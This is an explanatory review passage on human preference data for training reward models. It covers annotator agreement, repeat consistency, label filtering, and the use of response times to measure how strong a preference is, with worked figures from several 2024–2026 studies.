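Help can make each person more accurate but their combined answers worse. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, and an AI suggestion is right 80% of the time. If they adopt the suggestion half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, each person's accuracy rises to 75%. But the accuracy of a majority vote among 15 people falls from 95% to 82%, because a wrong suggestion leads many of them to make the same mistake. A reward model also pools many answers, so shared mistakes can harm it more than the same number of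 independent ones.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) can detect this influence. It compares crowdworkers who label quotations on their own with crowdworkers who see labels suggested by a language model. Some see the suggestions as plain text, some as the same text marked as coming from AI, and others as labels already highlighted in the interface. The standard for judging the labels comes from the people who worked without help, so the suggestions can't influence it.

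Developers could run a similar check in ordinary annotation work by having one group of people answer a random sample of pairs with help and another group answer the same pairs without it. If the two sets of answers differed consistently in one direction, experts could examine the pairs where they differed, without seeing the suggestions, and decide whether the help had corrected mistakes or introduced them.

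## Agreement and consistency in language-model preference data

Developers' preference datasets are far larger than the experiments described so far, but they are a limited test of whether people struggle with close pairs, because nobody varied the difficulty of the pairs on purpose and developers often remove the most disputed ones before analysts see the data. Annotators seem to agree more when two responses come from systems of clearly different quality. The evidence that "much better" is a more reliable answer than "slightly better" is weaker than it first appears.

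### Predicting a withheld vote

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from NVIDIA of about 40,000 response pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair, rating one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. These ratings are recorded as 1, 2 or 3, with the sign showing which response was preferred. Annotators could not choose a tie.

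Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether strong votes predict how another annotator will vote. They withheld one person's vote, kept the case only if all the remaining annotators favoured the same response, and averaged the strength of their votes. Then they checked whether the withheld vote favoured that response too.

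| Average strength of the other votes | Withheld votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.3. A larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 withheld votes, gave a difference of 4.2 points.

Withholding a vote matters because people always agree to some extent with a label that their own votes helped to make. If three people vote by tossing coins, any two of them agree half the time, but each agrees with the majority 75% of the time. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues average three votes and round to the nearest whole number, so two votes of 1 and one of −1 become 0, a tie. Any other label requires all three votes to be on the same side, so every vote agrees with its direction. Khorasani and colleagues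 therefore found 100% agreement between votes and these labels at every strength, and rightly drew no conclusion from it.

But withholding a vote doesn't remove the effect of an earlier filter. Wang and colleagues kept only the three votes closest to each other for each pair, and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than 2. A vote of 2 for one response and a vote of 1 for the other are 3 apart, so they can't both remain. The remaining votes can oppose each other only if each is a 1 ("slightly better"). Whenever they include a 2 or a 3, the withheld vote has to agree with them, which explains the 100% in the lower two rows.

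The filter alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose three annotators each favour the better response 80% of the time and pick a strength of 1, 2 or 3 at random, so that strength is unrelated to reliability. After the filter, agreement would be 96.7% in the first row and 100% in the other two, almost the same as in the audit. Strong votes may still be more reliable, but analysts would need the unfiltered votes to find out.

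The filter also raises the dataset's published agreement score, a weighted kappa of 0.89, and Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons the score is high. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

A strength of 2 may also mean different things in different parts of the dataset. One company managed the annotators for general, science and coding questions, whose labels cluster around "better", and another managed the multilingual annotators, whose labels cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators to hedge to different degrees, or that the multilingual questions were easier and produced more similar responses. If the difference comes from training, a program that treats strength as a measure of the reward gap is partly measuring how the annotators were trained.

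### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids the problem of shared labels by comparing people's choices with their own earlier ones. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored personal information, such as their job or recent events in their life, and the other did not. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

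| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The last column gives standard Wilson intervals computed from the counts. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is 15 points, but the interval for that gap runs from about −7 to 37, so these data are compatible with no difference. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 75 comparisons as independent, but they came from only ten people.

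The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Someone who first answered "slightly better" and later "about the same" has barely changed their mind, but doesn't count as preferring the same response both times. Such small shifts probably happen more often after "slightly better" than after "much better".

People were inconsistent even though the two answers usually differed in substance. For each participant, an AI model had picked the 15 pairs, out of 100 candidates, that differed most because of the personal information. The difficulty therefore more likely comes from weighing the differences than from seeing them. For example, an answer tailored to someone's job may be more useful to them but also narrower than they wanted.

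The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" answer. It predicted 72.8% of those choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated their own choices. But a model can score higher than that rate. If people choose independently each time, repeating 73.9% of their choices means that they pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the favourite would match about 85% of their answers.

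### How close the responses are

Analysts can also sort pairs by the quality of the systems that wrote the responses, a method that doesn't depend on how strongly each annotator expressed a view. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank research reports written by six AI systems, three reports at a time, with ties allowed. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked each set, and the researchers split the rankings into 600 pairs. The researchers also had a language model score the reports.

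| Systems compared | Experts agreed with each other | Experts agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Two of clearly different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Agreement fell when the systems were close, as the choice rule predicts, but the samples are small. If all pairs of the six systems were compared equally often, each pair came up about 40 times. The interval around 73.1% would then run from 58% to 84%, and the one around 55.3% from 40% to 70%.

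The analysis is also somewhat circular, because Hwang and colleagues used the experts' own final ranking to decide which systems were close. If experts happen to agree on which of two systems is better, they push the two apart in the ranking, and the pair then looks easy.

The treatment of ties matters more than any of these differences. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other did not. They write that half credit for such cases would raise overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but half credit could add at most 22.5 points, since only 45% of pairs counted as disagreements. The 82.9% figure is consistent with full credit, which would mean that the experts favoured opposite reports in only 17% of pairs. If so, an expert who calls a close pair a tie is making much the same judgement as one who slightly prefers one report.

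*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in judgements of simulated dementia-care conversations, with lower agreement on closer pairs. Kappa was 0.78 when annotators compared the paper's system with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.43 when they compared it with GPT-5.4. The annotators' written reasons on the closer pairs showed that they had different priorities, so some of the drop in agreement comes from differences in taste.

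People don't always agree less when the two options are close. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and agreed with each other 58.4% of the time when the arguments were close, 51.5% at a medium gap and 58.3% at a large one. But the gaps were estimated by a language model, and its estimates may not reflect everything people care about.

Agreement rates are hard to compare between datasets. Hwang and colleagues report that experts agreed 55.0% of the time in their study, compared with 68% or 84% in similar studies. They attribute part of the gap to the number and similarity of the systems being compared. A developer can raise a dataset's agreement rate by including weaker systems, without finding better annotators.

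### Disagreement and error

Suppose two pairs of responses each split annotators 60–40. On the first pair, everyone is unsure and picks response A 60% of the time. On the second, 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time on either pair, and collecting more votes from new people can't distinguish the two cases. Asking the same people again can, because they repeat their answer 52% of the time on the first pair and every time on the second.

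Each annotator finds the first pair hard and the second easy. For the second pair, a reward model with a single score per response can't represent both groups.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) suggests that many disputed pairs are of the second kind. It sorts 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets by cause. People disagreed about how long a response should be, how to lay it out, and whether the model should have refused the request. Other disputes were about personal taste or which of two refusals was better. All of these disputes can arise without anyone making a mistake. But each person voted only once on a pair, so the examples don't show how many annotators would have made the same choice again.

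Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider 151 cases where they had disagreed with the language model about whether a passage was relevant. The experts could keep their answer, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. Those who had written the questions themselves usually called it subjective, while those who knew the field less well switched more often. Switching may mean that the expert noticed something they had missed, or only that a confident explanation persuaded them.

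People can also agree on the wrong choice. If they all miss the same subtle error in a fluent response, they will probably make the same choice again three days later, so only someone who can spot the error can correct the label.

### Answers without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some answers in preference data reflect no preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where people asked about an unfamiliar policy often give an opinion to be polite, then give a different one months later. Other answers are preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

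Their most striking evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from AI models. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

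These proportions describe only the cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent. Among 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (about 20%) had ratings that differed by 15 points or more. Because these were ratings, some of the inconsistency may come from drifting standards, which would matter less in comparisons. But people comparing two ordinary greetings would still have to invent a preference unless they could answer "about the same".

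In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators rated them 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data more permissive. A simpler possibility is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 pass the filter whether or not they read the prompts, because their ratings can't vary much. Removing everyone else would then raise the average without making it more accurate.

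### What developers do with weak and disputed labels

A developer with a weak or disputed pair can drop it, give it less weight, record it as a tie or pay more people to judge it.

Dropping disputed pairs makes the remaining labels more accurate on average. Suppose one response is a point better than another and β is 1, so each annotator prefers it 73% of the time. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which three annotators agree, 41% of pairs with this gap remain, and 95% of their labels are right. Fitting a reward model to these labels would give a gap of 3 points instead of 1. Since every gap triples, the ranking of responses stays correct, but the model will predict far more agreement than people show.

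The same rule distorts the result when people's preferences really differ. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, three annotators will all agree on 28% of such pairs, and 23% of the labels that are kept will favour B. The filter reduces the minority's share by almost half, even though no annotator made a mistake.

Extra annotators help most on pairs of moderate difficulty. A majority vote of three raises accuracy from 73% to 82% when the gap between the two answers is one point, but only from 55% to 57% when it is 0.2. The developer would usually do better to use the two extra votes on other pairs than on a near-tie. Extra votes on near-ties are more useful for measuring how opinion is split than for identifying the better answer.

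HelpSteer3 keeps ties in its public release, where they make up 5.6% of the training records, but leaves them out of reward-model training. Its annotators could not rate two responses as equal, so under the rounding rule, a label of 0 made from three votes always means that they leaned slightly in opposite directions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a label of 0 means that one participant rated the responses as equal, which happened in 18% of the comparisons that the researchers kept.

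Khorasani and colleagues measured what happens when a developer uses strength instead of discarding weak pairs. They trained language models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, without a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward for each response. In their method, the training penalty depends on

(implied reward gap − margin) / q

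The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so the rewards for a "much better" pair have to end up further apart than those for a "slightly better" one. The scale q depends on the prompt and ranges from 0.5 to 2. A pair exactly at its margin has a quarter as much influence on training when q is 2 as when q is 0.5.

The table shows how often, over 800 prompts, a separate reward model scored each trained model's responses higher than those from ordinary DPO. One version also divides each response's score by its length, so that long responses don't dominate.

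| Training method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned q | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length correction | not given | 56.6% |
| Margins, learned q and length correction | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Margins based on stated strength alone made no detectable difference to the smaller model and gave the larger one a small advantage. The full method did much better, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the published intervals account only for variation in the choice of prompts. A program judged the responses, so the results don't show that people would prefer them.

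It is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators leads to better reward models, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Khorasani and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because a small network learns q from how far earlier trained models fall short of the margins, rather than from repeated human answers. They warn that q may reflect uncertain annotators, vague prompts or the models' own errors.

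### Hard for people or hard for a model

Developers often find suspicious pairs by checking where a trained model disagrees with the label. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a reward model over five public datasets, some with labels from AI models. In four datasets, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. It disagreed with the labels less often in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

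The researchers then combined the best parts of all five datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than the strongest dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. This is good evidence for careful selection, but it doesn't show how much removing disputed labels contributed, because they also selected for clear prompts and useful kinds of task, and found that filtering on the reward model's scores alone was not enough.

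A reward model may disagree with a label because the annotator made a mistake, because the two answers are nearly equal in quality, or because the reward model is wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a clear example of the third cause. On pairs where participants had called one answer much better, Skywork, an existing reward model, picked the same answer 52.9% of the time, which is close to chance. Participants repeated such choices 73.9% of the time. When Skywork was given the stored personal information, it scored the personalised answer higher in 81% of pairs, while people preferred that answer in 45%. Dropping every pair on which Skywork disagreed with the participants would remove the labels most able to correct this bias.

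Annotators who can't judge the content of two technical answers may still reliably choose the longer one with more headings. A model can easily learn to predict that choice, so its agreement with the label doesn't show that the question was easy for the person. In the same study, headings and length were the strongest predictors of people's preferences, although longer answers may also have been better.

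Developers could cheaply tell many of these cases apart by asking the same annotators to relabel a sample of the pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the label. If the annotators repeat their answers, the model probably has something to learn from those pairs, or the annotators share a bias that an expert should look for. If they often change their answers, the pairs are hard for people, and developers can give those pairs less weight.

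## Response time as a measure of difficulty

A program can record how long a teacher takes to answer without asking anything extra. People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value, so a slow answer may indicate a hard question and a weak preference. In theory, response times are most useful on easy questions, where choices reveal little about how strong a preference is. But slow answers have many other causes, and on one dataset of language-model comparisons, response times helped a reward model no more than random numbers did.

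### How long a decision takes

Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model. While someone compares options A and B, their evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, but on average it drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the reward gap between A and B. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. The barrier a represents caution, because raising it means the person needs more evidence to choose.

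If the noise has a standard size and the person has no initial leaning, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1. At an exact tie, the mean time is a². The first formula is the standard choice rule with β = 2a, so a more cautious person answers more reliably but takes longer.

If we score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average score is tanh(av). Dividing this by the mean time gives a simple result:

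average score / mean decision time = v / a

The table shows the model's predictions when a = 1, with times in seconds. The last two columns give the Fisher information that one answer provides about the size of the gap.

| Gap v | Picks the better option | Mean decision time | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
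| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the choices barely change but the mean response time roughly halves. The choice and the time together therefore give about 7 times as much information as the choice alone at a gap of 2 and about 190 times as much at a gap of 4, but no more at a tie.

The last column equals the mean decision time, so in this model each second of deciding gives as much information about the gap between the options on easy questions as on hard ones. But people also need time to look at the options. If that takes equally long for every question, a minute spent on near-ties still measures their gaps more precisely than a minute spent on easy questions measures theirs.

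Response times could also help separate β from the reward gap, which choices alone cannot do. Suppose two owners of a household robot both pick the slower clip 88% of the time. One has a gap of 1 and a barrier of 1, and takes 0.76 seconds on average. The other has a gap of 0.5 and a barrier of 2, and takes 3.05 seconds. The difference in times shows that the second owner has a weaker preference and is more careful.

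The other problem is learning how much each feature matters without asking about trade-offs. The robot could show one pair of clips that differs only in speed and another that differs only in distance from the wine glasses. If the owner values the better clip 4 points more in the first pair and 2 points more in the second, they will almost always choose the slower clip and the safer one, but on average they will decide about speed in half the time. Single decision times vary a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.12 seconds for speed and 0.32 seconds for distance, so the robot would need several answers to each kind of question.

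### Learning from repeated questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio of choices to response times to find a person's favourite among a fixed set of options in a limited amount of the person's time. They give the example of an online shop that asks people whether to buy or skip each product. Most people skip nearly everything, so their choices barely distinguish a product they dislike from one they almost bought, but how quickly they skip each product might show the difference.

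The learner asks the same questions repeatedly. For each question, it divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits a weighted sum of features to the results. After each round, it drops the options with the lowest estimated rewards. It estimates each reward divided by *a*, which doesn't affect which option ranks first.

Li and colleagues took three datasets of real choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, and simulated further answers from the fitted models. A learner consistently found the participant's favourite option more often with response times than without them. Another learner, which used only choices and prioritised near-ties, where choices are most informative, did worse than both versions of the first. Near-ties used more of the time budget, and the learner had to predict which questions would be near-ties from uncertain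 estimates.

This is a rare comparison of easy and hard questions per minute of a person's time rather than per query. But the learner interpreted response times with the same formula that generated them for the simulated people, so its assumptions about the times were certain to hold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be less reliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

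### Learning when each question appears once

Preference datasets for language models rarely include many answers from one person to the same question, so a learner can't average the times for each question. It has to predict the mean time from the options, and a wrong prediction will distort the reward. Suppose the true gap is 2, a is 1, and the mean time is 0.48 seconds. A learner that predicts 0.40 seconds will divide the average choice, 0.96, by 0.40 and estimate a gap of 2.4.

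Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem by having the learner choose the reward gap r that minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Here Y is the choice (scored as +1 or −1), T is the recorded decision time, and t is the predicted mean time. The learner also needs a rough first estimate of the gap, r₀, which can come from choices alone. The middle term offsets most of the error in t. If r₀ is 1.8 in the example above, the learner estimates a gap of 2.04 instead of 2.4. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in r₀ and t, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

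Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, their method estimates the weights at least as precisely as the choice-only method, given enough data. As preferences get stronger, the choice-only method's error grows exponentially, while their method's error grows polynomially. They also prove bounds for more complex rewards, including neural networks. In tests with linear rewards, small neural networks and preferences between images, their method beat both the choice-only method and the simpler use of response times. They describe the test data as synthetic and semi-synthetic, so these results don't show how well the method works with response times from annotators' ordinary work.

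The method corrects errors in the predicted time, but it still relies on recorded times that measure only deciding. Sawarni and colleagues write that misjudging how long people need to take in the options has only a second-order effect, but that isn't true for the formula above. If every recorded time includes an extra 0.1 seconds and the learner fits its predictions to those times, it will estimate a gap of 1.66 instead of 2, however good r₀ is. Sawarni and colleagues also note that in language tasks, the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text.

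### Whether choices alone are enough

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make a stronger case for recording response times. They want a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to infer a new person's reward from a few example answers without further training. They claim that this is impossible with choices alone, even with unlimited data and expressive transformers, but that adding response times makes it possible.

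The proof covers a much simpler network with one layer and linear attention. This network averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers. Suppose every pair differs by one unit of a single feature, and three people give that feature weights of 1, 2 and 4. Their average choices are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A network whose multiplier is right for the first person will estimate the weights as 1, 1.65 and 2.09, so it underestimates the stronger preferences.

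The choices do contain the missing information, though. Inverting the choice rule turns the three averages back into 1, 2 and 4, as ordinary logistic regression would with enough data. The proof therefore shows only a limit of that network. Response times help the network because dividing the average choice by the average time gives a number proportional to the weight, which a fixed multiplier can convert to the weight itself. Sun and colleagues report that adding response times made predictions for new people substantially more robust, on both synthetic and real decision data.

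### Ranking answers by strength

The methods above need a formula that links response time to preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, among similar comparisons, a faster answer tends to mean a stronger preference. The method can also use other signs of strength, such as agreement between annotators.

The program first groups comparisons whose response times should be comparable, such as those answered by one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison at the bottom, with a gap of zero between the rewards of its two responses. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this ranking with the gaps it assigns. To do so, the model must give each chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one, which keeps the gap above zero, and it must give larger gaps to comparisons that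 were answered faster.

The probability of a ranking is the chance of picking its comparisons in that order, one at a time, when the chance of picking each remaining comparison is proportional to exp(gap). Suppose the model predicts gaps of 2 and 1 for two comparisons. The chance of picking the first, then the second, then the imaginary one, which has a gap of 0, is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. If the second comparison was actually answered faster, the observed ranking would have a probability of only 22%, and training would push the gaps closer together or reverse them. When a group has only one comparison, the method is the same as the standard one.

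Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated choices and response times, with 50 training comparisons and five groups that answered at very different speeds. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons, averaged over 100 runs.

| Simulated answers | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random errors | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Standard choice rule, with noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
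| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Ranking response times without grouping them was worse than ignoring response times, because the program treated fast people's quick answers as signs of strong preferences. The gain was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, which is the most realistic of the three because it produces choices and times together.

The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of language-model responses. Four of its 227 annotators judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. For training, the researchers kept one randomly chosen answer per pair and discarded ties. They compared four ways of ranking the answers:

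- by response time, among pairs of similar length judged by the same annotator
- by stated strength, among answers from the same annotator
- by the agreement of all four annotators, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as a half, with opposing votes subtracted
- at random, as a control

The next table gives the average scores of 30 reward models of each kind on two public benchmarks.

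| Ranked by | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (choices only) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

On RewardBench 2, the study's main benchmark, training with response times gave a score 5.4 points below training on choices alone. A random order did about as badly, so training a model to reproduce a meaningless ranking lowered its score. Stated strength raised the score by 0.6 points over choices alone, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and agreement raised it by 3.0.

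Response times slightly improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, but this isn't evidence that the times were informative, because any ranking seems to limit overfitting. Ranking by response time gave 72.4% accuracy, against 70.9% for choices alone, and random order gave 72.2%. The choice-only model also reached 74.2% when it went through the training data twice instead of three times.

Agreement worked best, matching the choice-only model's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so it took nearly three times as many annotations in total. The ranking method also mattered. Using the agreement scores as soft labels in the standard method gained only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

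The method needs a fairly accurate signal of difficulty. When the researchers shuffled the agreement scores of half the comparisons, the method performed worse than the choice-only model, although a version that ranked only two comparisons at a time was much less affected. They therefore used rankings of two for response times, but this wasn't enough to overcome the noise.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained agents on three simulated movement tasks and a driving task, using differences in programmed reward to indicate how strong each preference was. Their method generally did better, but with only five runs each, many differences were within the margin of error. Because the ranking of preference strength came from the programmed reward, these tests provide no evidence about human response times.

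### Why the times failed on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation procedure was to blame. MultiPref's annotators chose a response, rated its helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, stated the strength of their preference, and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of this. Someone with a clear preference and a lot to say about it could take longer than someone who barely preferred one response.

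Response time was much more strongly correlated with text length than with agreement. For a typical annotator, the correlation between time and length was 0.47. The correlation between time and agreement was −0.05 across the whole dataset and −0.08 within a typical annotator's answers, so faster answers went with more agreement. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the within-annotator correlation to −0.05. Longer texts tended to produce slightly less agreement, so length accounted for part of the already weak relationship between time and agreement.

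These correlations may understate how well response time measures difficulty for one person. When annotators have firm but different preferences, agreement is low even though each may find the choice easy and answer quickly.

### From slow to hard, and from hard to close

Inferring a weak preference from a slow answer relies on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong: that the answer was slow because the question was hard, and that the question was hard because the options were close in value.

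Most corrections in these papers deal with the first step.

| Other influence on time | Correction | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are faster than others | Rank each person's answers separately | One person's pace can change with practice, boredom or fatigue |
| Longer texts take longer to read | Rank texts of similar length together | People may skim, and small groups leave fewer answers to compare |
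| People need time to take in the options | Subtract a fixed delay | The delay may depend on the options |
| Interruptions | Use the order of times instead of their size | An interrupted answer still ranks as the weakest |
| Careless speed | Track people's eyes to check attention, as Li and colleagues suggest | Needs extra equipment, and they have not tested it |

Finer groups remove more of the influences on response time other than difficulty, but they soon leave many comparisons with no others in their group to be ranked against. When Kaufmann and colleagues grouped MultiPref's answers only by annotator, this happened to 2% of comparisons. The share rose to 42% when they also divided the texts into 32 bands by length.

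Interruptions cause the largest errors in methods that use the response times themselves. Suppose someone answers the same question ten times, the true gap is 2, and the answers take 0.48 seconds on average. If a phone call adds 20 seconds to one answer, the mean rises to 2.48 seconds, and dividing the average choice by this mean gives an estimated gap of 0.39. In a ranking, the same phone call would move only one comparison to the bottom of its group.

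Careless answers have the opposite effect. When questions repeat, quick guesses largely cancel out. If half of the answers to that question were guesses made in 0.1 seconds, the average choice would fall to 0.48 and the mean time to 0.29, giving an estimate of 1.66. The choices alone would give 0.53, so including the times makes the estimate more robust in this case. But when each question appears only once, a program that ranks by speed treats a careless guess as one of the person's strongest preferences, and half of those guesses are wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that careless annotators may explain why ranking everyone's answers together by response time did worse than random order on held-out MultiPref pairs.

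A slow answer can also mean that someone is judging well. People who used DxHF or FARPLS took longer than those with a plain display, but their answers were more accurate or more consistent. Using response time to compare difficulty across displays would make the questions wrongly appear harder with this help.

The second step assumes that a hard question is one where the options are close in value, which fails when the question is hard for some other reason. If a bad camera angle lets someone see only a quarter of a large difference, their evidence builds up at a quarter of the rate, and their choices and response times will look like those for options closer in value. Trade-offs may cause a similar mistake, since if people need longer to weigh an advantage against a disadvantage, the program will estimate a smaller gap than the real one. Ranking response times by annotator and length corrects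 neither problem.

Designers can at least record times that are easier to interpret. The program could ask for the choice before any ratings or reasons and log the time of that choice separately. It could also show the two responses one after the other and start timing once the second has been open long enough to read. Kaufmann and colleagues expect times to be more useful with simple two-way choices, and a developer could test this at little expense by repeating some questions. If, among texts of similar length, slow answers change more often than fast ones when the question is repeated, the times probably measure difficulty for those annotators. The developer could then use them to help decide which answers to check, even if they are too ambiguous to measure preference strength.
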